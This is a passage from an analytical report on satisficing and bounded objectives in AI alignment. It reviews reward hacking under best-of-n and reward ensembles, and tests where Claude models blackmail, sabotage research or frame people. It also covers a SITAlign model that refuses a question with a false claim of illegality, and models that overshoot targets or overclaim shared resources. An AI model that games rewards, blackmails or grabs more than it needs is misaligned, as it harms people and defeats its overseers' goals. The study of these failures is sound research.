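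This gives the developers a default for the slack, which a threshold alone does not. It also reduces the pressure to make success more certain. Suppose the reference model takes 26 units each of x and y nine times out of ten, and otherwise takes everything, 50 of each. Success earns a reward of 1, and one unit in ten is unusable. With λ at 0.1, training raises the chance of taking everything only from 10% to 12%. With λ at 0.001, it raises the chance to nearly 100%. A capped reward can therefore produce something close to a satisficer if the reference model is moderate and the penalty is strong enough to outweigh tiny gains in reliability.

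### Averaging several reward models

Another protection is to fit several reward models, for example in separate training runs, and average their scores. Thomas Coste and colleagues found in experiments that such *ensembles* reduce reward hacking. Monteiro Paes and colleagues later proved that the loss from using imperfect rewards shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of models n grows, so quadrupling the number of models roughly halves the loss.

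The proof assumes that the models' errors cancel out on average, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues leave systematic errors for future work. This is a serious limitation because reward models often learn from the same raters. Suppose these raters are too impressed by confident answers, so every reward model overrates such answers by 1 point. Each model also makes independent errors of about 2 points. Averaging 16 models reduces the independent errors to about 0.5 points but leaves the shared error at 1 point. With λ at 0.25, the shared error makes a confident answer 55 times as likely as it should be.

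Unlike a single reward model, an ensemble gives developers a rough range of error, but averaging the scores discards this information. Suppose three reward models score one answer at 9, 9 and 1, and another at 6, 6 and 6. The first has the higher average. But if 5 is good enough, the second answer meets the threshold on all three models and the first on only two, so a robust satisficer would choose the second. To use this rule, developers would need scores on a common scale with a meaningful threshold, which preference comparisons don't provide. The rule also wouldn't remove errors that all the models share.

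### Thresholds for all rewards but one

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) presents SITAlign, a method that uses thresholds more directly. Developers choose one main reward to maximize, such as helpfulness, and set a minimum for each of the others, such as harmlessness. They don't retrain the model. SITAlign instead changes how the model picks each *token*, the word or piece of a word that it writes next:

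1. It takes ten likely next tokens.
2. For each token, it estimates how the finished answer would score on every reward, by sampling ways the answer might continue.
3. It calculates how much weight each secondary reward needs in order to reach its minimum. A reward that would meet its minimum anyway gets no weight.
4. It picks a token at random, favoring those with a high weighted score but staying fairly close to the original model's probabilities.

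SITAlign therefore maximizes a weighted sum at each step, but the thresholds determine the weights. If the main reward in the stock example is x, and the thresholds require at least 20 units of y and 10 of z, this kind of rule gives all the slack to x and chooses (70, 20, 10), which people value at 16.0. If the developers forget z, it chooses (80, 20, 0).

Someone still has to choose the thresholds. The SITAlign researchers had a model answer prompts from a safety dataset, scored the answers from −36 to 0 with a reward model, and asked GPT-4 which were harmless. GPT-4 judged over 90% of the answers scoring at least −12 to be harmless, so −12 could serve as the threshold. That still lets some harmful answers through. The threshold also applies to the expected score, so an equal mixture of answers scoring −4 and −20 would meet it, because the average is −12.

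Two theorems bound how far SITAlign can fall short of an ideal solution. The first covers the error from estimating how answers will continue, and the second covers the error from approximating the weights. The second bound gets looser as the thresholds and weights rise. Both bounds apply to a combined measure of the main reward and the requirements, so they don't guarantee that every requirement is met.

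The researchers tested SITAlign on three pairs of goals: helpfulness with harmlessness, helpfulness with humor, and the quality of a summary with its faithfulness to the original. GPT-4 compared each method's answers with a baseline model's, and a method's score was the share of its answers that were at least as good. SITAlign had to score at least 50% on the secondary goal. On helpfulness, it beat a leading method, which maximizes a weighted sum of the goals, by 22.3% in the first test and by about 10% in the second.

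However, the weighted sum did better on the secondary goals. A method that stops at 50% on harmlessness has more room for helpfulness, so the result shows that SITAlign makes the tradeoff developers ask for, but not that the tradeoff is good. Raising the threshold increased the secondary score slightly before it leveled off, and reduced helpfulness.

One example also shows the limits of the list of requirements. When asked what tools someone would need to dismember a body, SITAlign's model declined to answer and suggested consulting a funeral director about legal ways to dispose of human remains. Its answer also included the very doubtful claim that information about such tools is illegal. In that test, developers had set a threshold for harmlessness but none for truthfulness.

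SITAlign stops raising a secondary score once that score reaches its threshold, which should reduce the exploitation of errors in that reward model. But it still maximizes the main reward, including any errors in it. The paper leaves open whether satisficing reduces overoptimization, in which a model pushes a flawed score so high that true quality falls.

### Stopping before the best-scoring answer

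A simpler way to use a reward model is *best-of-n* sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and only the one with the highest score is kept. Monteiro Paes and colleagues calculated the highest average score that any method could reach for a given divergence from the reference model. In tests on summaries and safe answers, best-of-n came close to this limit throughout, while two widely used training methods, PPO and GRPO, stayed far below it. But the limit applies to the reward model's score, and if that score is flawed, a method that raises it efficiently can also be efficient at exploiting the flaws.

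Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. Suppose an answer's true quality equals its rank by the reward model, from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), except that the top tenth of answers are worthless.

| Answers sampled | Average rank of the chosen answer | Average true quality |
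|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.29 |
| 50 | 0.98 | less than 0.01 |

Quality peaks at three answers and then collapses, although the reward model's score keeps rising. Khalaf and colleagues call this peak the hacking threshold. They also describe three other possible patterns, in which quality rises throughout, falls throughout, or falls before it rises.

They also state a theorem that no other pattern is possible, whatever the true quality of each answer. The theorem holds in the more natural case where true quality rises with the score up to a point and then falls, but it doesn't hold in general. Suppose an answer has quality 1 if its score is between the 60th and 80th percentiles or in the top thousandth, and 0 otherwise. Average quality then rises to 0.30 at three answers, falls to 0.03 at 25, and rises again to 0.63 at 1,000.

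Khalaf and colleagues devised an algorithm called HedgeTune to find the peak. It uses a set of answers that have both reward-model scores and true scores. It can also tune a softer version of best-of-n, which usually picks a high-scoring answer but not always the highest. In their experiments, stopping at the estimated peak reduced reward hacking with little extra computation. The method protects against reward-model errors that appear in the scored answers. If the model later produces answers that the reward model overrates in a new way, the estimated peak may be wrong.

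HedgeTune limits the number of answers, whereas Simon's rule would take the first answer that is good enough. In the example in the table, a model that takes the first answer from the top half gets an average quality of 0.56, better than best-of-n achieves with any number of answers, and it needs only two tries on average. This rule is the same as a quantilizer with q = 0.5. The advantage depends on the threshold, because a model that accepted only answers from the top tenth would always get a worthless one.

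### Preparing for the worst case

Developers may have no examples of the failure they fear and no idea how likely it is. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) tests a small learning agent designed for this situation. The agent follows infra-Bayesianism, a theory in which an agent uses probabilities where it has grounds for them and otherwise judges each option by the worst possibility on its list. This worst-case rule is maximin, so the agent has no threshold.

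In one test, the agent chooses repeatedly between two slot machines. The first pays 1 point with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown and possibly hostile mechanism can change the probabilities at every step. The agent always picks the second machine, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. Even a long run of wins on the first wouldn't change its choice, because the mechanism could lower that machine's probability as soon as the agent switched to it. As Aryal and colleagues acknowledge, an agent that considered every permitted combination of probabilities equally likely would also pick the second machine.

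Another test allows some learning. One machine gives a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%, but in a "risky" world the better machine also has a chance of losing the agent 1,000 points. The infra-Bayesian agent does not assign a probability to the world being risky. A conventional Bayesian agent does, and its estimate can be wrong. The table shows results for Bayesian agents that always take the option with the highest expected reward. Regret, as in Robust Decision Making, compares the agent with the best policy for the same world.

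| True chance of a risky world | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, estimates 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, estimates 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, estimates 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent avoids the disaster that follows from a bad estimate, but its caution makes it do much worse than it could when the world is almost certainly safe. It also relies on someone including the trap among the possibilities it considers. The experiment was very small, with two machines, a handful of outcomes and no changing situation to track. Aryal and colleagues call it a proof of concept, and nobody yet knows how to apply the method to large neural networks.

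### Constitutions as vague, plural objectives

The methods so far all need numbers, but developers can also describe in ordinary language how they want a model to behave. Anthropic's *constitution* for Claude, for example, describes how Claude should act and why. In this report's terms, the constitution is a plural objective because it covers many values, and a vague one because it doesn't give each value an exact weight.

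Training has to settle some of what the constitution leaves open. To turn the constitution into training examples, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, divided it into sections and had Claude Sonnet 4 write conversations in which a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma. Claude then rewrote each answer to fit the relevant section as closely as possible. Each final answer settles a particular conflict between values, so the model that rewrote the answers, rather than the people who wrote the constitution, did much of the weighing.

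They tested the training on fictional scenarios in which an AI can blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The table shows how often differently trained versions of Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved.

| Extra training | Rate of misbehavior |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples with more reasoning about ethics | about 3% |
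| Advice to users about their own dilemmas | about 1% |
| The same kind of advice, without the final rewriting | 19% |

The model improved much more when the examples of good behavior also explained why the behavior was right. Training on advice worked even though the advice was about a user's choices rather than an AI's, and it took about 1/28 as much text as the best training on temptations.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. Together these reduced the rate of blackmail in one test from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In a smaller model, the benefits of training on constitutional documents lasted through further training that rewarded harmless behavior.

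These results are encouraging, but they don't show that vagueness or plurality helps. Kutasov and colleagues didn't compare the constitution with an equally well-explained document that had a single goal or exact weights. They also measured how often models did something clearly wrong, which is weak evidence of how the models trade one good against another. And they don't think this training would stop a model from learning to exploit a reward that encourages exploitation. A constitution doesn't remove the pressure to score higher if developers later train the model with flawed scores.

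A model can also know what its constitution says without fully adopting it. When Kutasov and colleagues asked models what Claude believes, the answers differed from those the models gave about their own beliefs. The gap persisted in Claude Opus 4.5, a later and better-behaved model.

Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly and attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues saw this when they trained directly on temptations like those in their test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did. Similarly, a model could learn to leave enough for others in every training example and still take all of a resource the examples never mentioned.

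*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides some evidence on the other side. In the study, AI agents developed training methods against ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents hadn't trained on, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. They outperformed methods from 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. But existing benchmarks could already measure these problems, and the new tests covered the same problems. Anthropic adds that the simulated conversations are only a stand-in for real use, and that the experiment didn't test whether the gains last after extensive training on other tasks.

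## How trained models behave when given several bounded objectives

A model can score well throughout training and still lose track of a limit during a long task. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested two language models, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, for such failures on tasks that a few lines of code could do. Each model did each task ten times, with 100 steps per run. At every step, the model received the full record of the run so far and answered with one or two whole numbers.

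| Task | Sensible behavior | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest potatoes, which regrow faster when more remain | Take a steady amount and keep the stock high | Took too little | Took too much, without exhausting the stock |
| Keep one quantity near a target despite random changes | Consume any shortfall, otherwise nothing | Mostly succeeded | Mostly succeeded |
| Keep two independent quantities near their targets | The same for each | Often drove one far above its target | Often drove one far above its target |
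| Divide up to 10 units a step between two goods with diminishing returns | Keep the two totals about equal | Often put everything into one good | Often put everything into one good |

In the two tasks with targets, the supply was unlimited, so the two quantities did not compete. The researchers told the models that they would receive a reward after each step, that small deviations from a target carried no penalty, and that they should "optimise for the best rewards."

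Pihlakas and Kuriakose do not report failure rates. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a post about the project by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, explains that averages would hide the pattern, because runs go wrong at different steps and do not always favor the same quantity. That is a good reason to print individual runs, but they could still have counted the failures. They published a separate file of failed runs, and the numbering of its sheets suggests that GPT-4o-mini went wrong in some way in at least nine of its ten runs with two targets.

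### From balance to excess

In one of these runs, GPT-4o-mini kept both quantities, A and B, within 5 units of their targets for several steps. It then began adding to B when B was already too high.

| Step | Consumed for A and B | A compared with target | B compared with target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 and 0 | +4 | +3 |
| 8 | 0 and 5 | −2 | +5 |
| 12 | 0 and 5 | +3 | +33 |
| 31 | 0 and 15 | +6 | +309 |
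| 35 | 0 and 35 | +6 | +418 |
| 99 | 0 and 325 | −6 | +10,984 |
| 100 | 6 and 0 | +3 | +10,978 |

The target for B was 100. From step 31 on, the model usually raised its consumption of B by 5 at each step. In another run, it managed both quantities for about 40 steps, then consumed between 3 and 10 units of B at almost every step and finished 227 above the target.

Claude 3.5 Haiku's failures with diminishing returns also started from sensible choices. In one run, B was ahead by 14 units after four steps, so the model shifted toward A. It divided the next three harvests 6–4, 7–3 and 8–2 in A's favor, which almost closed the gap. But it continued to 9–1 and then 10–0, and took only A for the last 90 steps. The final totals were 1,076 of A and 154 of B. Under the square-root measure from the stock example, those totals score 45.2, compared with 49.6 for an even split, so even a gross imbalance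 can lower an agent's score by only 9%.

The harvesting task produced a different kind of failure. By the end of one run, GPT-4o-mini was taking 2, 3 and 4 potatoes in rotation, and the stock returned to its maximum of 20 every time. An agent maximizing its harvest would have taken 4 at every step, since the stock would still have recovered fully.

### Whether the models became maximizers

Pihlakas and Kuriakose argue that the models did not simply become incoherent, because their failures systematically resembled those of a runaway optimizer. The results do show this resemblance, but the models' choices do not fit a maximizer of B. The supply was unlimited and any whole number from zero up was allowed, so a maximizer could have asked for a million units at once. The models were not maximizing their reward either. As Pihlakas (2025) points out in *Black-box interpretability methodology blueprint*,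 the model carried on even after the rewards turned negative.

Repetition explains more of the details. Language models learn to continue patterns in text, and after a few steps the record consists largely of the model's own answers. A model could continue the steady increases of 5, the rotation of 2, 3 and 4, and the drift from 6–4 to 10–0 without having any goal. Pihlakas and Kuriakose include this explanation, which they call self-imitation, among their hypotheses. Self-imitation fits less well with the run that ended 227 above target, where the amounts rose and fell irregularly.

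The run in the table also suggests that the model has trouble doing nothing. In every later step that the researchers printed, it added to A if A was below its target and to B otherwise. It seems to have treated each step as requiring it to consume something. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suspect a similar weakness, although both models could wait when they had only one quantity to manage.

A general failure to read a long list of numbers is unlikely to explain the results, because GPT-4o-mini was still correcting A at the end of the same runs. At step 100 in the table, A was 6 units short and the model consumed exactly 6. The length of the record may still have contributed. The record was far from filling the space available for it, but models can make mistakes well before that point. A record with two quantities also contains about twice as many numbers as a record with one, and the experiment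 did not separate the effect of the number of goals from that of the amount of text.

Models can also fail at long tasks without any sign of maximizing. Pihlakas and colleagues cite Vending-Bench, a test in which models run a simulated vending machine business. Every model had some runs that broke down after it misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order, and the models rarely recovered. The breakdowns had no clear connection to when the model's context window filled up.

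Models struggle with diminishing returns partly because the instructions are unclear. Performance improved when the instructions included a sentence saying that balancing the two totals is beneficial. The project's code repository, *BioBlue* by levitation-opensource, lists Claude 3.5 Haiku as mostly successful with this hint and unsuccessful without it. GPT-4o-mini still failed in some runs, including one in which it moved from 5–5 to 0–10 in five steps and never returned.

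The instructions are a weaker explanation for the runs with two targets. The researchers used nearly the same wording for one target, where both models did well, and the models often handled two targets correctly at first. But the researchers gave the instructions only at the start, so the models may have followed them less closely as the record grew.

Simple controls could distinguish these explanations. The model needed only the latest state to choose correctly in these tasks, so researchers could delete the record and show it only that B is 200 above its target. If the model still added to B, repetition of its earlier answers could not be the cause. Pihlakas proposed this test in June 2025, along with tests of shorter records, regular reminders of the instructions, different wording and other models. The revised paper of February 2026 does not include these tests.

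The evidence also covers only the original two models, which were small and are now several generations old. They had to answer with only numbers and could not first reason about what each quantity needed. A newer model that reasons before it answers might avoid the problem, or it might repeat itself in its reasoning too, as Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest. Neither their experiments nor their later plans show which is more likely.

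### Trained agents in gridworlds

Pihlakas and Kuriakose also hypothesize that developers train language models on a plain sum of several rewards, which gives the models no reason to balance the rewards. This might explain why a model treats ten units of A and none of B as no worse than an even split, but not why it moves to that extreme, since every division of ten units has the same sum. It also doesn't explain the overshooting of targets, where consuming more of B did nothing for A.

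In older experiments with much simpler agents, Smith and colleagues compared a plain sum of the objectives with their soft maximin rule and with an agent that first kept side effects within a threshold and then pursued its task. The agents learned by trial and error in *gridworlds*, small simulated maps on which they move from square to square. Each agent received one reward for its task and another for avoiding side effects. The researchers graded it on a separate score that it never received.

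In one task, the agent had to get past a box. It could push the box aside in a way it could later undo, or take a quicker route that permanently jammed the box in a corner. In another, a shortcut led through doors that the agent was supposed to close behind it. In the remaining two, it delivered bottles and might drop some on the way. The table shows average post-training scores from a later version of the experiment, with 100 training runs per entry.

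| Task | Plain sum | Threshold first | Soft maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | −4.0 | 40.0 | 4.4 |
| Doors | 25.0 | 43.0 | 43.0 |
| Breakable bottles | 27.4 | 36.0 | 36.0 |
| Unbreakable bottles | 43.7 | 43.6 | 43.6 |

The plain-sum agent left the doors open and jammed the box. The threshold agent did well on all four tasks. The soft maximin agent succeeded with the doors and bottles but usually failed with the box. Its average score on the box task is what 19 successes at 40 points and 81 failures at −4 would produce.

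These results depended on the scale of the side-effect reward. When it was ten times as large, soft maximin scored 40 on the box task as well. When it was a tenth as large, both soft maximin and the threshold agent scored −4. So a threshold protected the box only if someone had matched it to the size of the penalty. All the agents also had a reward that covered the relevant side effects, so the experiment didn't test how they would treat a good that no reward covered.

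During training, however, soft maximin caused less damage than the threshold agent in eight of nine versions of the original experiment's breakable bottles task. This matters if an agent has to learn in the real world, where it can't undo its early mistakes.

Later researchers worked on making such agents learn reliably. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse et al., 2022) introduced learning methods for goals in strict order of priority and proved that they converge on the right behavior. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) found practical problems in earlier methods, including agents that never reached their goal. As with Metoyer's agents, an agent with a sensible objective can still fail if the training method can't handle that objective.

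Pihlakas (2024), in *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*, built another set of gridworlds based on bodily needs. He trained agents with three standard methods, for about a million steps in each of 100 runs, and compared them with random movement and hand-written rules. He also tested GPT-4o-mini, but only once per task because of the cost. The scores below come from maps that changed between training and testing.

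| Task | Random movement | Best trained agent | GPT-4o-mini | Hand-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat as much as possible | 0.9 | 19.9 | 20.0 | 19.9 |
| Keep food near a target | −90.8 | −90.7 | −92.8 | 8.2 |
| Keep food and drink near targets | −181.8 | −182.1 | −185.5 | 16.1 |
| Share one source of food | −87.5 | −81.8 | 11.4 | 41.5 |

Agents that were nearly perfect at eating without limit did no better than chance at eating the right amount. The hand-written rules show that the task was possible. The scores combine penalties for too much and too little, so we can't tell from them whether the agents overate or starved. GPT-4o-mini failed here even with a single target, though it could manage one in BioBlue. In the gridworld it also had to find its way to the food, and it no longer saw its rewards during the test.

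The harvesting task shows that such scores can be misleading. Random movement scored 9.0 and the hand-written rules 0.6, because the random agent took so long to find the food that plenty had time to grow.

### Taking more than one needs

In most of these tasks, an agent that went to excess lowered only its own score. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) uses three scenarios in which several language models share a resource and have to keep it from running out. A model may take more because it expects the others to do so, which makes a large harvest harder to interpret.

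*Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (2026) reports figures for a similar situation, in which agents with different needs requested units of a common resource under several sets of rules. The results below are for GPT-4.1 Mini instructed to promote everyone's total welfare. The overclaim ratio measures how far the agents' claims exceeded their needs.

| Rules | Overclaim ratio | Efficiency |
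|---|---|---|
| No cap on requests | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| A cap the agents could not see | 0.02 | 0.96 |
| A cap they could see | 0.07 | 0.90 |
| A visible cap, and an instruction to request only what they need | 0 | 0.93 |
| Higher prices when demand is high | 0.04 | 0.97 |

Without a cap, the agents claimed far too much even though their stated goal included the welfare of others. Adding one plain instruction to a visible cap eliminated the excess. This supports the view that unclear instructions cause some overshooting, at least in short exchanges.

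A few agents treated the cap as a target. Among 256 decisions by agents that needed less than 30 units, 16 requests were for exactly the cap when the agents could see it, and 2 when they couldn't. None were for exactly the cap when the agents were told to request only what they needed. The researchers made these comparisons after seeing the data and describe them as exploratory, so other models and settings could give different results.

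### Losing a goal and pursuing it too far

Suppose a model manages a stock of 100 units, with targets of 20 each for x and y. It reaches (20, 20, 60), where the last number is what remains for everyone else. It then behaves like GPT-4o-mini from step 31, adding 15, 20 and 25 units to y, and ends at (20, 80, 0), which people value at 13.4. The agent that maximizes its chance of getting at least 20 usable units each of x and y ends at (50, 50, 0). Both leave nothing for everyone else, but only the model has stopped pursuing its targets. The model's score under the set-point formula falls from 0 to −3,600, whereas the agent's extra units make it slightly more likely to succeed.

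Because the extreme behavior in BioBlue lowered the agent's score on the objective it was given, the experiment is evidence that some models fail to maintain several goals over a long task. It doesn't show whether a model that does maintain them would go to extremes.

The two problems call for different remedies. Reminders, a shorter record or a simple program that blocks consumption above the target could all help a model that loses track of its goals, and more capable models may need such help less often. Reminders would not restrain the agent that takes (50, 50, 0), because its objective favors that choice, and greater capability would only help it find more ways to make success certain.
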